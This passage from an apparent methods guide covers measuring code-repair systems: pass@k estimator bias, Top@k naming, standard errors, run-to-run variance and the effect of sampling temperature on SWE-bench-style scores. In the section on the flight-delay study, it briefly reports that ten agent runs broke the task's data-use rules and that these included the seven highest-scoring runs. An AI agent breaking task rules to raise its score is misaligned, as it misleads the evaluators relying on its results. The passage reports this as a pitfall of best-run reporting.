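With three successes, the simpler formula happens to be exactly right and the unbiased estimate is too high. But the evaluator doesn't know the true p, so they can't tell when this has happened. Over all outcomes, the unbiased estimates average 0.832, while the simpler formula's average is seven points lower.

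The shortfall occurs because the curve 1 − (1 − p)⁵ rises steeply at first and then flattens. One success too few lowers the result by 0.160, while one too many raises it by 0.090, so chance errors in the estimate of p don't cancel out.

More attempts reduce the bias, to about 1.4 points with 50 attempts in this example. But Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. A team that draws more samples would therefore report a higher pass@k for the same model, simply because its estimates of p are more precise.

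### Averaging over tasks

The evaluator should compute pass@k for each task and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first gives a different answer when k is above 1, and it can be far too high. The three HumanEval problems mentioned earlier, which Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, show the difference:

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.900 | 1.000 |
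| Medium | 0.170 | 0.606 |
| Hard | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.544 |

Putting the average pass@1 of 0.358 into the formula gives 1 − 0.642⁵ = 0.89 instead of the correct 0.54. The 0.89 would be right if the three problems were equally difficult, but extra attempts add little on the easy problem and rarely help with the hard one.

Independent samples often include the same patch several times. The evaluator should keep every copy when estimating pass@k, because the number of copies reflects how often the system produces that patch. Suppose the three accepted patches in the earlier example are identical and the seven failures include only three distinct patches. Removing duplicates would leave one success among four patches and lower the pass@1 estimate from 0.30 to 0.25. For Top@k, evaluators can remove duplicates from the list before scoring if the system would also remove them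 for its users, but the report should mention it.

### Counting tests as attempts

In the estimator, n is the number of attempts and c is the number accepted. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which evaluators instead use the number of tests for n and the number of tests passed for c. A single patch that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976, while a patch that passes two of five tests, the same share, gets 1.000.

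Both patches failed, so the correct values for each are n = 1 and c = 0. This gives a pass@1 of 0, and one attempt is too few to estimate pass@5. The mistake is to count the ten tests as ten attempts, when a patch must pass all ten to count as one success.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a coding agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. The results show what the mistake would do to a real evaluation. The last column applies the faulty calculation to their counts:

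| Task | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Regression tests passed | Resolved? | Faulty pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-12907 | 2 of 2 | 13 of 13 | yes | 1.000 |
| astropy-13033 | 0 of 1 | 20 of 20 | no | 1.000 |
| astropy-13236 | 0 of 2 | 644 of 644 | no | 1.000 |
| astropy-13398 | 0 of 4 | 63 of 68 | no | 1.000 |
| astropy-13453 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 9 | no | 0.778 |

The agent resolved one task in five, but the faulty scores average 0.96. The plain share of tests passed is still high, at an average of 0.80. Most tests in a large project check behaviour that already worked, so a patch that changes almost nothing will pass them. For astropy-13236, the agent's patch passed 644 of 646 tests without fixing the issue.

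It is unclear how common the mistake is. Jiang and colleagues call it current practice, but they document it only in their own benchmark, CodeBench, where they demonstrated the inflation on simulated data. They also call the corrected score "reliability@k", although it is ordinary pass@k. A reader can check for the error by finding out how many patches the system produced for each task. An evaluation with only one patch per task can't support a pass@5 score.

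Attempts are also not always independent. If an agent sees why its first patch failed before it writes a second, both patches belong to one longer attempt, so the estimator doesn't apply to them as separate attempts. The evaluator can instead treat the whole conversation as one attempt and repeat it from the start.

### Different measures under one name

Some papers use the name pass@k for scores computed from a ranked list. *Repair Is Nearly Generation* (Joshi, Cambronero and colleagues, 2022) presents RING, a tool that uses Codex to repair small mistakes in six programming languages. RING samples candidates and ranks them by average log-probability, and the paper reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass@50. Because the candidates are ranked, the first two scores are really Top@1 and Top@3.

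The RING and FLAME papers use different names for the same kind of score. Both use exact match on RING's test set of 273 Excel formulas. The RING paper reports a "pass@1" of 0.76 for Codex with a fixed set of example repairs. The FLAME paper reports Top@1 and Top@5, with a Top@1 of 0.76 for the largest Codex model with three examples.

RING's results also use different acceptance rules for different languages. An Excel repair has to match the expected formula, and RING scores 0.82 with examples chosen to suit each error. A Python repair only has to parse and differ from the buggy program by fewer than five tokens, and RING scores 0.94. The Python rule doesn't check whether the program does what its author wanted, so the higher score doesn't show that RING is better at repairing Python than Excel.

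According to *Dr. Boot*, papers also differ in how they estimate pass@k. Most papers after the Codex paper use its estimator, but one on the tool Self-Edit appears to use the older method of drawing exactly k samples. Both methods are unbiased, but the older one is noisier, so a small difference between two papers' scores means less if either paper used it. A larger problem, which *Dr. Boot* also mentions, is that some papers decode greedily while others sample.

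### Comparing scores across rules and list lengths

An exact-match Top@5 and a test-based pass@5 differ in both the acceptance rule and how the system produces its candidates. Suppose system X has an exact-match Top@5 of 50% and system Y has a test-based pass@5 of 60% on the same tasks. These scores don't show which system is better, because tests might also accept many of X's patches that differ from the reference.

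The comparison is more useful if the scores are reversed. Any patch that matches the reference should also pass the tests, provided the reference does. If X has an exact-match Top@5 of 60%, its test-based Top@5 is at least 60%. X would then be more likely to produce at least one passing patch in five tries than a system with a test-based pass@5 of 50%.

The length of the list also matters, since Top@k can only rise or stay the same as k grows. Liu and colleagues use Top@1 and Top@5 only for SARGAM's general code edits. For bug repair, they score lists of up to 1,250 patches, made by retrieving up to 25 similar patches and having Codex generate 50 candidates from each. They run Defects4J's tests on the candidates and count a bug as repaired only if a passing patch is identical to the developer's.

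Using tests did not make these scores more lenient. The developer's patch passes the tests, so searching all 1,250 candidates for an exact match should find the same repairs. SARGAM repaired 40 of 75 single-line bugs in Defects4J 1.2, so its exact-match Top@1250 score is 53%. This score doesn't measure how often the correct patch ranked first or in the top five.

KNOD and AlphaRepair repaired 48 and 45 of the same bugs, but with up to 5,000 patches each. Liu and colleagues believe SARGAM would do about as well with similar resources, but they didn't test this. On single-line bugs from Defects4J 2.0, SARGAM repaired 42, compared with 36 for AlphaRepair and 34 for KNOD. SARGAM repaired more of these bugs with a quarter as many patches, so the different list lengths don't undermine this result.

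Even when two systems have lists of the same length, the choice of k can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested SARGAM's code edits on top of several existing models. With PLBART and medium-length methods, SARGAM added 4.6 points at Top@1 but only 1.3 at Top@5. With NatGen and short methods, it added 1.8 points at Top@1 and 4.9 at Top@5. Reporting only one of the two cutoffs would give a misleading picture of where SARGAM helps.

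Differences between models can also shrink as k grows. Without further training on repairs, FLAME had a Top@1 of 0.71 on the 273 formulas, compared with 0.55 for the smaller Codex model. At Top@5, the scores were 0.88 and 0.85. After further training, Codex led at Top@1, 0.79 to 0.76, but FLAME led at Top@5, 0.89 to 0.88. That last difference is only about three formulas, so the two were practically tied.

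Finally, two Top@5 scores can be computed from different numbers of candidates. For code edits, SARGAM generates five candidates and counts all of them. For the Codex models in the FLAME paper, Joshi and colleagues drew 50 samples, ranked them and counted the five ranked highest. Selecting five from 50 samples can give a higher score than generating only five.

The most extreme case is a system that runs the scoring tests itself and moves a passing patch to the top of its list. Codex-S solved 77.5% of HumanEval when Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick the best of 100 samples, about twice its 37.7% with one sample. The 77.5% is a pass@100 score, but it could be reported as Top@1 for a system with access to those tests. Papers that publish a Top@k score therefore need to report how many candidates the system generated before ranking them and whether the ranking used the scoring tests.

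## Repeating the run and stating the uncertainty

Suppose a system solves 250 of 500 tasks and every patch is judged correctly. The score of 50% could still have been different, because the benchmark could have contained other tasks and because the system might write different patches on a second try. Evaluators need to distinguish these two sources of uncertainty, since repeating the run reduces only the second.

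### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far off the estimate typically is. For one run with a pass or fail on each task, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With 250 of 500 tasks solved, this gives √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, here from 45.6% to 54.4%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points.

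The standard error of 2.2 points includes uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. A system that always solves the same half of the tasks and one that solves every task half the time would both have this standard error after one run. The first would score exactly 50% on every repeat, so all its uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The second system's score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and averaging ten runs would reduce that to 0.7.

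Real systems fall between these extremes. With K runs, the formula becomes

SE² = (T + R/K) / n

where T is the variance of the solve probabilities across tasks and R is the average variance of the verdict on a single task. More runs shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough runs can make the score on a fixed benchmark as precise as anyone likes, but no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

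For strong systems, the choice of tasks often adds more uncertainty than the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified four times without a specification, and it scored 85.0%, 86.0%, 84.4% and 84.8%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.68 points, while the standard error of a single run is 1.6 points. Based on how often each task's result changed between runs, averaging the four runs lowers the standard error only to about 1.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to about 1.4.

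A common mistake is to put every attempt into the formula as if it were a separate task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. Over all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could change the score between sessions. The standard deviation of a session's score was about 1.0 point. Treating the session's 512 attempts as independent gives 1.75 points, which overstates how much the score varies when the same tasks are rerun. It also understates the standard error for new tasks, which is about 3.0 points, because the session contains only 128 different tasks.

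The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django, so a system that works well on Django code gains on many tasks at once. Miller gives a correction for related questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage.

Small benchmarks need a different method. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue that the usual formula understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if a system repairs none of 35 vulnerabilities, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a system with a true repair rate of 8% would also repair none about one time in 20.

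### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

A benchmark that happens to contain many easy tasks raises the scores of both systems but changes the difference between them much less. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each task and taking the standard error of those differences. The more the systems agree on which tasks are hard, the more this reduces the uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues' results show how much using the same tasks can reduce the standard error. Claude solved 425 of the 500 tasks unaided in one run, and 421 in another where it also had to write its own specification. It solved 404 tasks both times, 21 only without the specification and 17 only with it. If the two runs had used different tasks, the difference of 0.8 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Because they used the same tasks, only the 38 tasks solved in just one run contribute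 to the standard error, which is about √38/500, or 1.2 points. The difference is still smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Most of that remaining noise comes from the runs themselves. On average, two runs of the unaided setting disagreed on about 29 tasks, not many fewer than the 38 on which the two settings disagreed. Repeating the runs therefore helps more when comparing similar systems than when estimating one system's score. The task-by-task calculation requires the verdict for each task, so publishing these verdicts is more useful than publishing the total alone.

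### Ten runs of the same agents

The largest study of run-to-run variation in code repair is by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used three models with openly available weights:

- Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model;
- DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents;
- Devstral-2, a larger model built for coding agents.

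The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that give a model its tools and return the results. They wrote one of them, the minimal nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models had been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was part of DeepSWE-preview's training. They ran each model in each scaffold at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developers suggest (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2), which made 12 settings. Ten runs of each setting on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified produced 60,000 attempts, with 1.88 million tool calls.

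Within a single setting, the best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These are four of the settings:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
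| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% | 25.2% |

The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which tends to grow with the number of runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the scores follow a normal distribution, two single runs of the same system will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A team that ran its system ten times and published the best score would overstate the average by about 2.3 points. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from one run per system, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers rarely state how many runs they used.

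The variation also depends on the number of tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations of 3.45 to 4.14 points for four agents on 87 tasks. Scaling the 1.5 points from 500 tasks down to 87 gives 3.6, so the smaller benchmark probably explains most of the difference. But each of those reported standard deviations comes from only three runs.

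### Why temperature 0 did not remove the variation

There is no sign in the ten-run study that temperature 0 made the scores more stable, although in theory greedy decoding should make every run identical. The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the suggested temperature, and in some settings it was higher. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, it was 1.2 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 at the suggested temperature. With only ten runs per setting, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be chance.

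One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

A language model computes each token's probability from a huge number of such sums. The server usually handles many users' requests in one batch, and the contents of the batch can change the order of the additions. This barely changes the probabilities, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. *VeeReview* (2026) explains that greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling but not from arithmetic. Bjarnason and colleagues also list parallel processing and hardware-specific optimisations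 as causes.

In an agent, one changed token can alter everything that follows, because the model reads its own earlier text at each step. Bjarnason and colleagues show this with a Django task that asks for a change to the `Paginator` class, which splits a long list into pages. A program should be able to loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted this task twice in nano-agent at temperature 0:

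1. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning.
2. At token 94, the first run proposed to "search" for the class, while the second proposed to "check" Django's source code.
3. The first run then searched inside one particular file, whose path it had assumed. The second searched the whole directory.
4. The first run had guessed the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke Python's syntax, and the task failed.
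5. The second run saw more of the surrounding code, put the method in the right place and passed.

The two runs could also have diverged later for other reasons, so this example doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. Testing that would require restarting the model many times from each version of the sentence. But the example shows how a choice between two equally sensible words can lead to different commands and then different patches.

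Early differences like this are typical. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding medians were tokens 9 and 32. Even at temperature 0, the runs diverged within about the first 1% of the text.

An agent's environment can also change between runs. In *WatchPoint*, a study of coding agents that build websites, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) found that a web server sometimes took too long to start, so the agent saw an error and looked for a fault that didn't exist. Commands could also time out in one run but not another, and files could appear in a different order.

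Making a run repeatable would not remove the uncertainty. At its usual temperature, a model might solve one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it might solve the first task every time and never solve the second. The score would no longer vary between runs, but it would depend more on which tasks are in the benchmark. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends averaging several runs at the temperature of interest.

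### Verdicts that change while the score stays the same

Two runs can have the same score and still solve different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on both of two runs over 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified. Its scores on four runs were within 1.6 points of each other, but 54 of the 500 tasks (10.8%) passed in some runs and failed in others.

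The *WatchPoint* study gives a similar figure, 11.5%, but it is harder to interpret. Yang, Yang and Liu ran the same model twice at temperature 0, once with automated feedback after a failed first attempt and once without. They reasoned that the feedback could not affect first attempts, so any difference between those had to be noise. The verdict changed on 113 of 980 tasks.

However, the tasks came in chains of 20, and an agent that failed a task twice had to skip the rest of its chain. Feedback that helped the agent pass one task could therefore let it reach and pass later tasks that it would otherwise have skipped. The two sets of first attempts were not fully equivalent, so some of the 113 changes may be due to the feedback. The chains also amplify random variation, because one early failure can prevent many later passes. On five projects where feedback was off in both runs, the share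 of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 38% to 17%.

The tests usually contribute little of this variation. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes rerunning the tests on archived patches six times each. For 23 patches (1.19%), the most common verdict in the reruns differed from the recorded one, and all six reruns agreed on each of these. Nine of the 23 belonged to two tasks whose tests need to fetch a web page, which the isolated test machine couldn't do. Such differences come from the setup, so averaging over reruns doesn't remove them.

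Language models that act as judges are much less stable. In *VeeReview*, a model judged whether different parts of a code change matched each other, and 25% of its verdicts differed between identical reruns, while the results of a fixed-rule check never changed. If a model decides which patches are acceptable, the evaluator should run it several times on the same patches to measure how much of the variation comes from the judge.

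### How many runs are enough

Before comparing two systems, an evaluator can calculate how many runs each one needs. The calculation uses the standard deviation between runs (σ), the smallest gain worth detecting (δ), a significance level and a power. At the usual 5% significance level, two equally good systems will appear to differ in one evaluation out of 20. With a power of 80%, the evaluator will detect a real gain of size δ four times out of five.

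1. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. At the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors.
3. For a real gain to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.
4. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

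n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)²

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gain of 2 points, n = 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, so each system needs nine runs. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36 runs. On 500 tasks with two systems, that is 9,000 attempts for the 2-point gain and 36,000 for the 1-point gain. Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers of runs per system for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their study:

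| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With one run each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, and the evaluation would detect a real 2-point gain only about 16% of the time. The smallest numbers in the table apply only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, because a single run is not enough to estimate it.

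Measuring σ for the systems in question is worthwhile. With the σ of 0.68 points measured for Claude Opus 4.8, about eight runs would be enough to detect a 1-point gain, instead of 36. That σ was estimated from only four runs, so a cautious evaluator would plan for a few more than eight.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. It can show that one system does better on those tasks, but a claim about other tasks also has to account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Miller's version of the formula includes both sources of uncertainty. In his example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

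Systems that involve training have a third source of variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from two systems that differed only in their random training seeds. The study found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, although the test's false positive rate should have been only 5%. The training seed can affect every answer at once, so running one trained repair model ten times would not reveal this variation. A paper that claims a better training method should therefore train the model more than once.

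Noise is a larger problem for a team that cares about one task, because the noise can't average out over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested three agents with two models each and ran every pairing 52 times. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the chance that the program would rank a delayed flight above a punctual one.

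The typical standard deviation across runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared agents using three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The task was not bug repair and the score was not pass or fail, so these numbers don't carry over directly to repair benchmarks.

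The study also found that reporting only the best run can be misleading. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about which data the program could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores. Excluding those ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages.

### What laboratories report

According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 averages most of its coding scores over five trials. The card takes competitors' scores from their own published cards instead of rerunning their models.

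Five trials are enough to make run-to-run noise small on a benchmark of 500 tasks. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average of five has a standard deviation of 0.3. But the choice of tasks still gives Fable 5's 95% score on SWE-bench Verified a standard error of just under 1 point. The competitors' scores come from other cards, so readers can't compare the models task by task, and the scaffolds and numbers of trials may also differ.

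Readers also need to check what an error bar represents. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that developers often leave out error bars, and that the ones they publish almost always show one standard error. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. For the system that solved 250 of 500 tasks, one standard error is ±2.2 points and the 95% interval is ±4.4 points. According to the same post, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

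Rankings of many models need a further correction, because among 20 comparisons between equally good models, an average of one will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, applies such a correction to a public ranking, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

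## Choosing and reporting the temperature

Repeated runs at one temperature show how much a score varies at that temperature. Changing the temperature can also change the average score, as it did by 15 points for one agent. The best temperature depends on the model, the number of attempts and probably the rule for accepting a patch.

### How temperature rescales the probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model first computes a number called a logit. The decoding software divides each logit z by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

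pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / ( exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … )

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For any other temperature T, the formula is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In the bounds-check example, the model has written `index` and gives `>` a probability of 0.5 and `>=` a probability of 0.3. Suppose the remaining 0.2 goes to `==`. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the first column of the table. At a temperature of 2, the steps are the same, but with square roots instead of squares.

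| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` (wrong) | 0.658 | 0.500 | 0.415 |
| `>=` (right) | 0.237 | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| `==` (wrong) | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.263 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. If the most likely token is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the model choose it more often. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at 0, and that setting means greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely token.

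### Why more attempts favour a higher temperature

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, each of which depends on one token with the probabilities above. In the first task the likeliest token is right, and in the second, as in the bounds check, the second-likeliest is. These are the average scores:

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.369 |
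| pass@5 | 0.500 | 0.868 | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| pass@10 | 0.500 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.987 |

With one attempt, it is best to take the most likely token every time, which solves the first task but never the second. More attempts don't help at temperature 0, because they all produce the same answer. At higher temperatures, each attempt is slightly less likely to solve the first task, but repeated attempts soon make up for that and also solve the second. The best of these four temperatures is therefore 0 for one attempt, 1 for five and 2 for ten.

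Real patches contain many tokens, which limits how high the temperature can usefully go. Suppose a patch needs 100 tokens, and at temperature 1 the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong alternative 0.01. The model writes the whole patch correctly 37% of the time at temperature 1, 99% of the time at 0.5, and about once in 14,000 attempts at 2.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter Codex model on HumanEval was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, and pass@k requires only one of them to work. The two best scores come from different sets of samples, so nobody using the model at a single temperature would get both.

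Later evidence supports the general pattern, although the numbers don't carry over. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S*, tested newer models on programming-contest problems and counted a problem as solved if any of several samples passed. Scores rose when the temperature increased from 0.2 to 0.7, but no further at 0.95. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, did worse at the higher temperatures.

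Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o to write 548 Java methods from their descriptions, ten times each at temperatures of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. Developers had added all the methods to their projects after the model's training cutoff. The share of responses that compiled and passed the tests barely changed, from 36.4% at temperature 0 to 37.7% at 2.0. But over ten tries, the model wrote at least one passing version of more methods at 1.2 and 2.0 than at the lower temperatures. For example, at temperature 0 it kept making the same mistakes in a method that checks whether a matrix has rows of unequal length, and all ten attempts failed. Some of its attempts at 1.2 and 2.0 passed.

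Temperature hardly changes GPT-4o's pass@1, so reporting only that score would make temperature seem unimportant. Donato and colleagues advise against setting the temperature to 0 just to avoid repeating requests, because this hides what the model can do with several tries.

They also varied top-p, a setting that restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. In the temperature comparison it was 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens and may explain why a temperature of 2.0 did so little harm. At a temperature of 1.2, lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0 raised the share of passing responses from 37.6% to 49.3%. This is hard to explain, because a top-p of 0 should leave only the most likely token, just as a temperature of 0 does, yet the temperature-0 runs scored 36.4%. The two experiments may have differed in some other way, such as how OpenAI's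 service handles a top-p of 0. I wouldn't adopt the paper's recommended combination of temperature 1.2 and top-p 0 without testing it.

### The effect depends on the model

In the ten-run study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the effect of lowering the temperature to 0 differed sharply between models:

| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Score there | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
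| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in one scaffold and 15 lower in the other when the temperature was reduced to 0. With ten runs per setting, differences that large can't be due to chance. Devstral-2's scores changed by half a point or less, well within the noise. But its suggested temperature is already close to 0, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do at 1.0.

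These are pass@1 scores, and the two-task example suggests that a low temperature would be best for pass@1. Coding agents may be an exception because a single attempt involves many steps. An agent can notice a failed command and try something else, so some variety within the attempt could help it find a command that works. Bjarnason and colleagues also attribute DeepSWE-preview's gain to exploration, though they didn't test this explanation.

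The choice of temperature can reverse a comparison between models. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 10.5 points at the suggested temperatures but loses by 3.1 points at temperature 0. An evaluator who set every model to temperature 0 for fairness would conclude that the further training had made the model worse.

The best temperature also differed between models in a study of program repair. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had models translate buggy Java code into English and back, in the hope that the bug would disappear on the way. They generated ten candidates for each of 423 bugs and counted a bug if at least one candidate passed all the tests:

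| Temperature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 121 |
| 0.4 | 112 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 138 |
| 0.8 | 123 | 129 |
| 1.0 | 130 | 136 |

GPT-3.5 did best at a temperature of 1.0 and GPT-4o-mini at 0.6. Both did much worse at 0, as expected when the ten candidates are nearly the same. GPT-4o-mini's peak is less certain, because each figure comes from one run and the model's count falls by nine bugs between 0.6 and 0.8, then rises by seven at 1.0. The two-bug difference between 0.6 and 1.0 therefore means little.

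The best temperature can depend on the bug, even for one model. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) had Codex models repair two kinds of security flaw at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures helped with C programs that wrote past the end of a buffer but hurt with Python programs open to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. Across all settings, the models repaired the C flaw in only 2.2% of the programs that compiled, and the Python flaw in 29.6%. This fits the formula, since higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, which tends to help when the right answer is unlikely and hurt when it is among the most likely.

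### Exact match and tests may favour different temperatures

A higher temperature produces more wrong patches, which fail both exact match and the tests. It also produces more rewordings of correct patches, which pass the tests but fail exact match. The exact-match score should therefore fall more than the test score as the temperature rises, at least when the model gets one attempt and its most likely wording is the developer's.

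The difference could be large for long patches. Suppose a model always finds the right repair, but the patch involves ten choices that affect only its wording, such as the order of operands. At temperature 1, the model picks the developer's option with probability 0.9 each time. The formula then gives these results:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's option, one choice | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
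| Developer's option, all ten (exact match) | 0.885 | 0.349 | 0.056 |
| Passes the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An evaluator using exact match would see a model that collapses as the temperature rises, and one using tests would see no change.

With many attempts, the best temperature for exact match could be higher or lower than the best one for tests. It could be higher if the developer's wording is unusual, because a higher temperature makes the model more likely to produce that wording at least once, and a match in any of 100 samples would count as a success.

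This is an argument rather than a measured result. Testing it would require scoring the same samples by both rules at several temperatures. Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) came close to doing this in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 repair 20 short Python programs three times at each of three temperatures, ran tests and measured textual similarity. The share of outputs that passed fell from 70% at temperature 0 to 66.7% at 0.5 and 61.7% at 1.0, while the average similarity across their tables barely changed, at 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73.

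That is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the evidence is weak. Passing outputs fell from 42 to 37 out of 60, which could be chance. The measure is also the share of characters in common rather than an exact match, and the paper sometimes describes it as comparing outputs with each other and sometimes as comparing them with the correct program.

### Pooling attempts from several temperatures

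Some evaluators draw attempts at several temperatures and pool them. Suppose a system solves a task in eight of ten attempts at a temperature of 0.2 and in none of ten at 1.0. The pooled pass@1 is 8/20, or 0.40, and the usual estimator gives a pooled pass@5 of 0.95. Neither figure matches the system's results at either temperature. At 0.2, pass@1 is estimated at 0.8 and pass@5 at 1, while at 1.0 both are estimated at 0. The pooled scores also depend on which temperatures the evaluator included.

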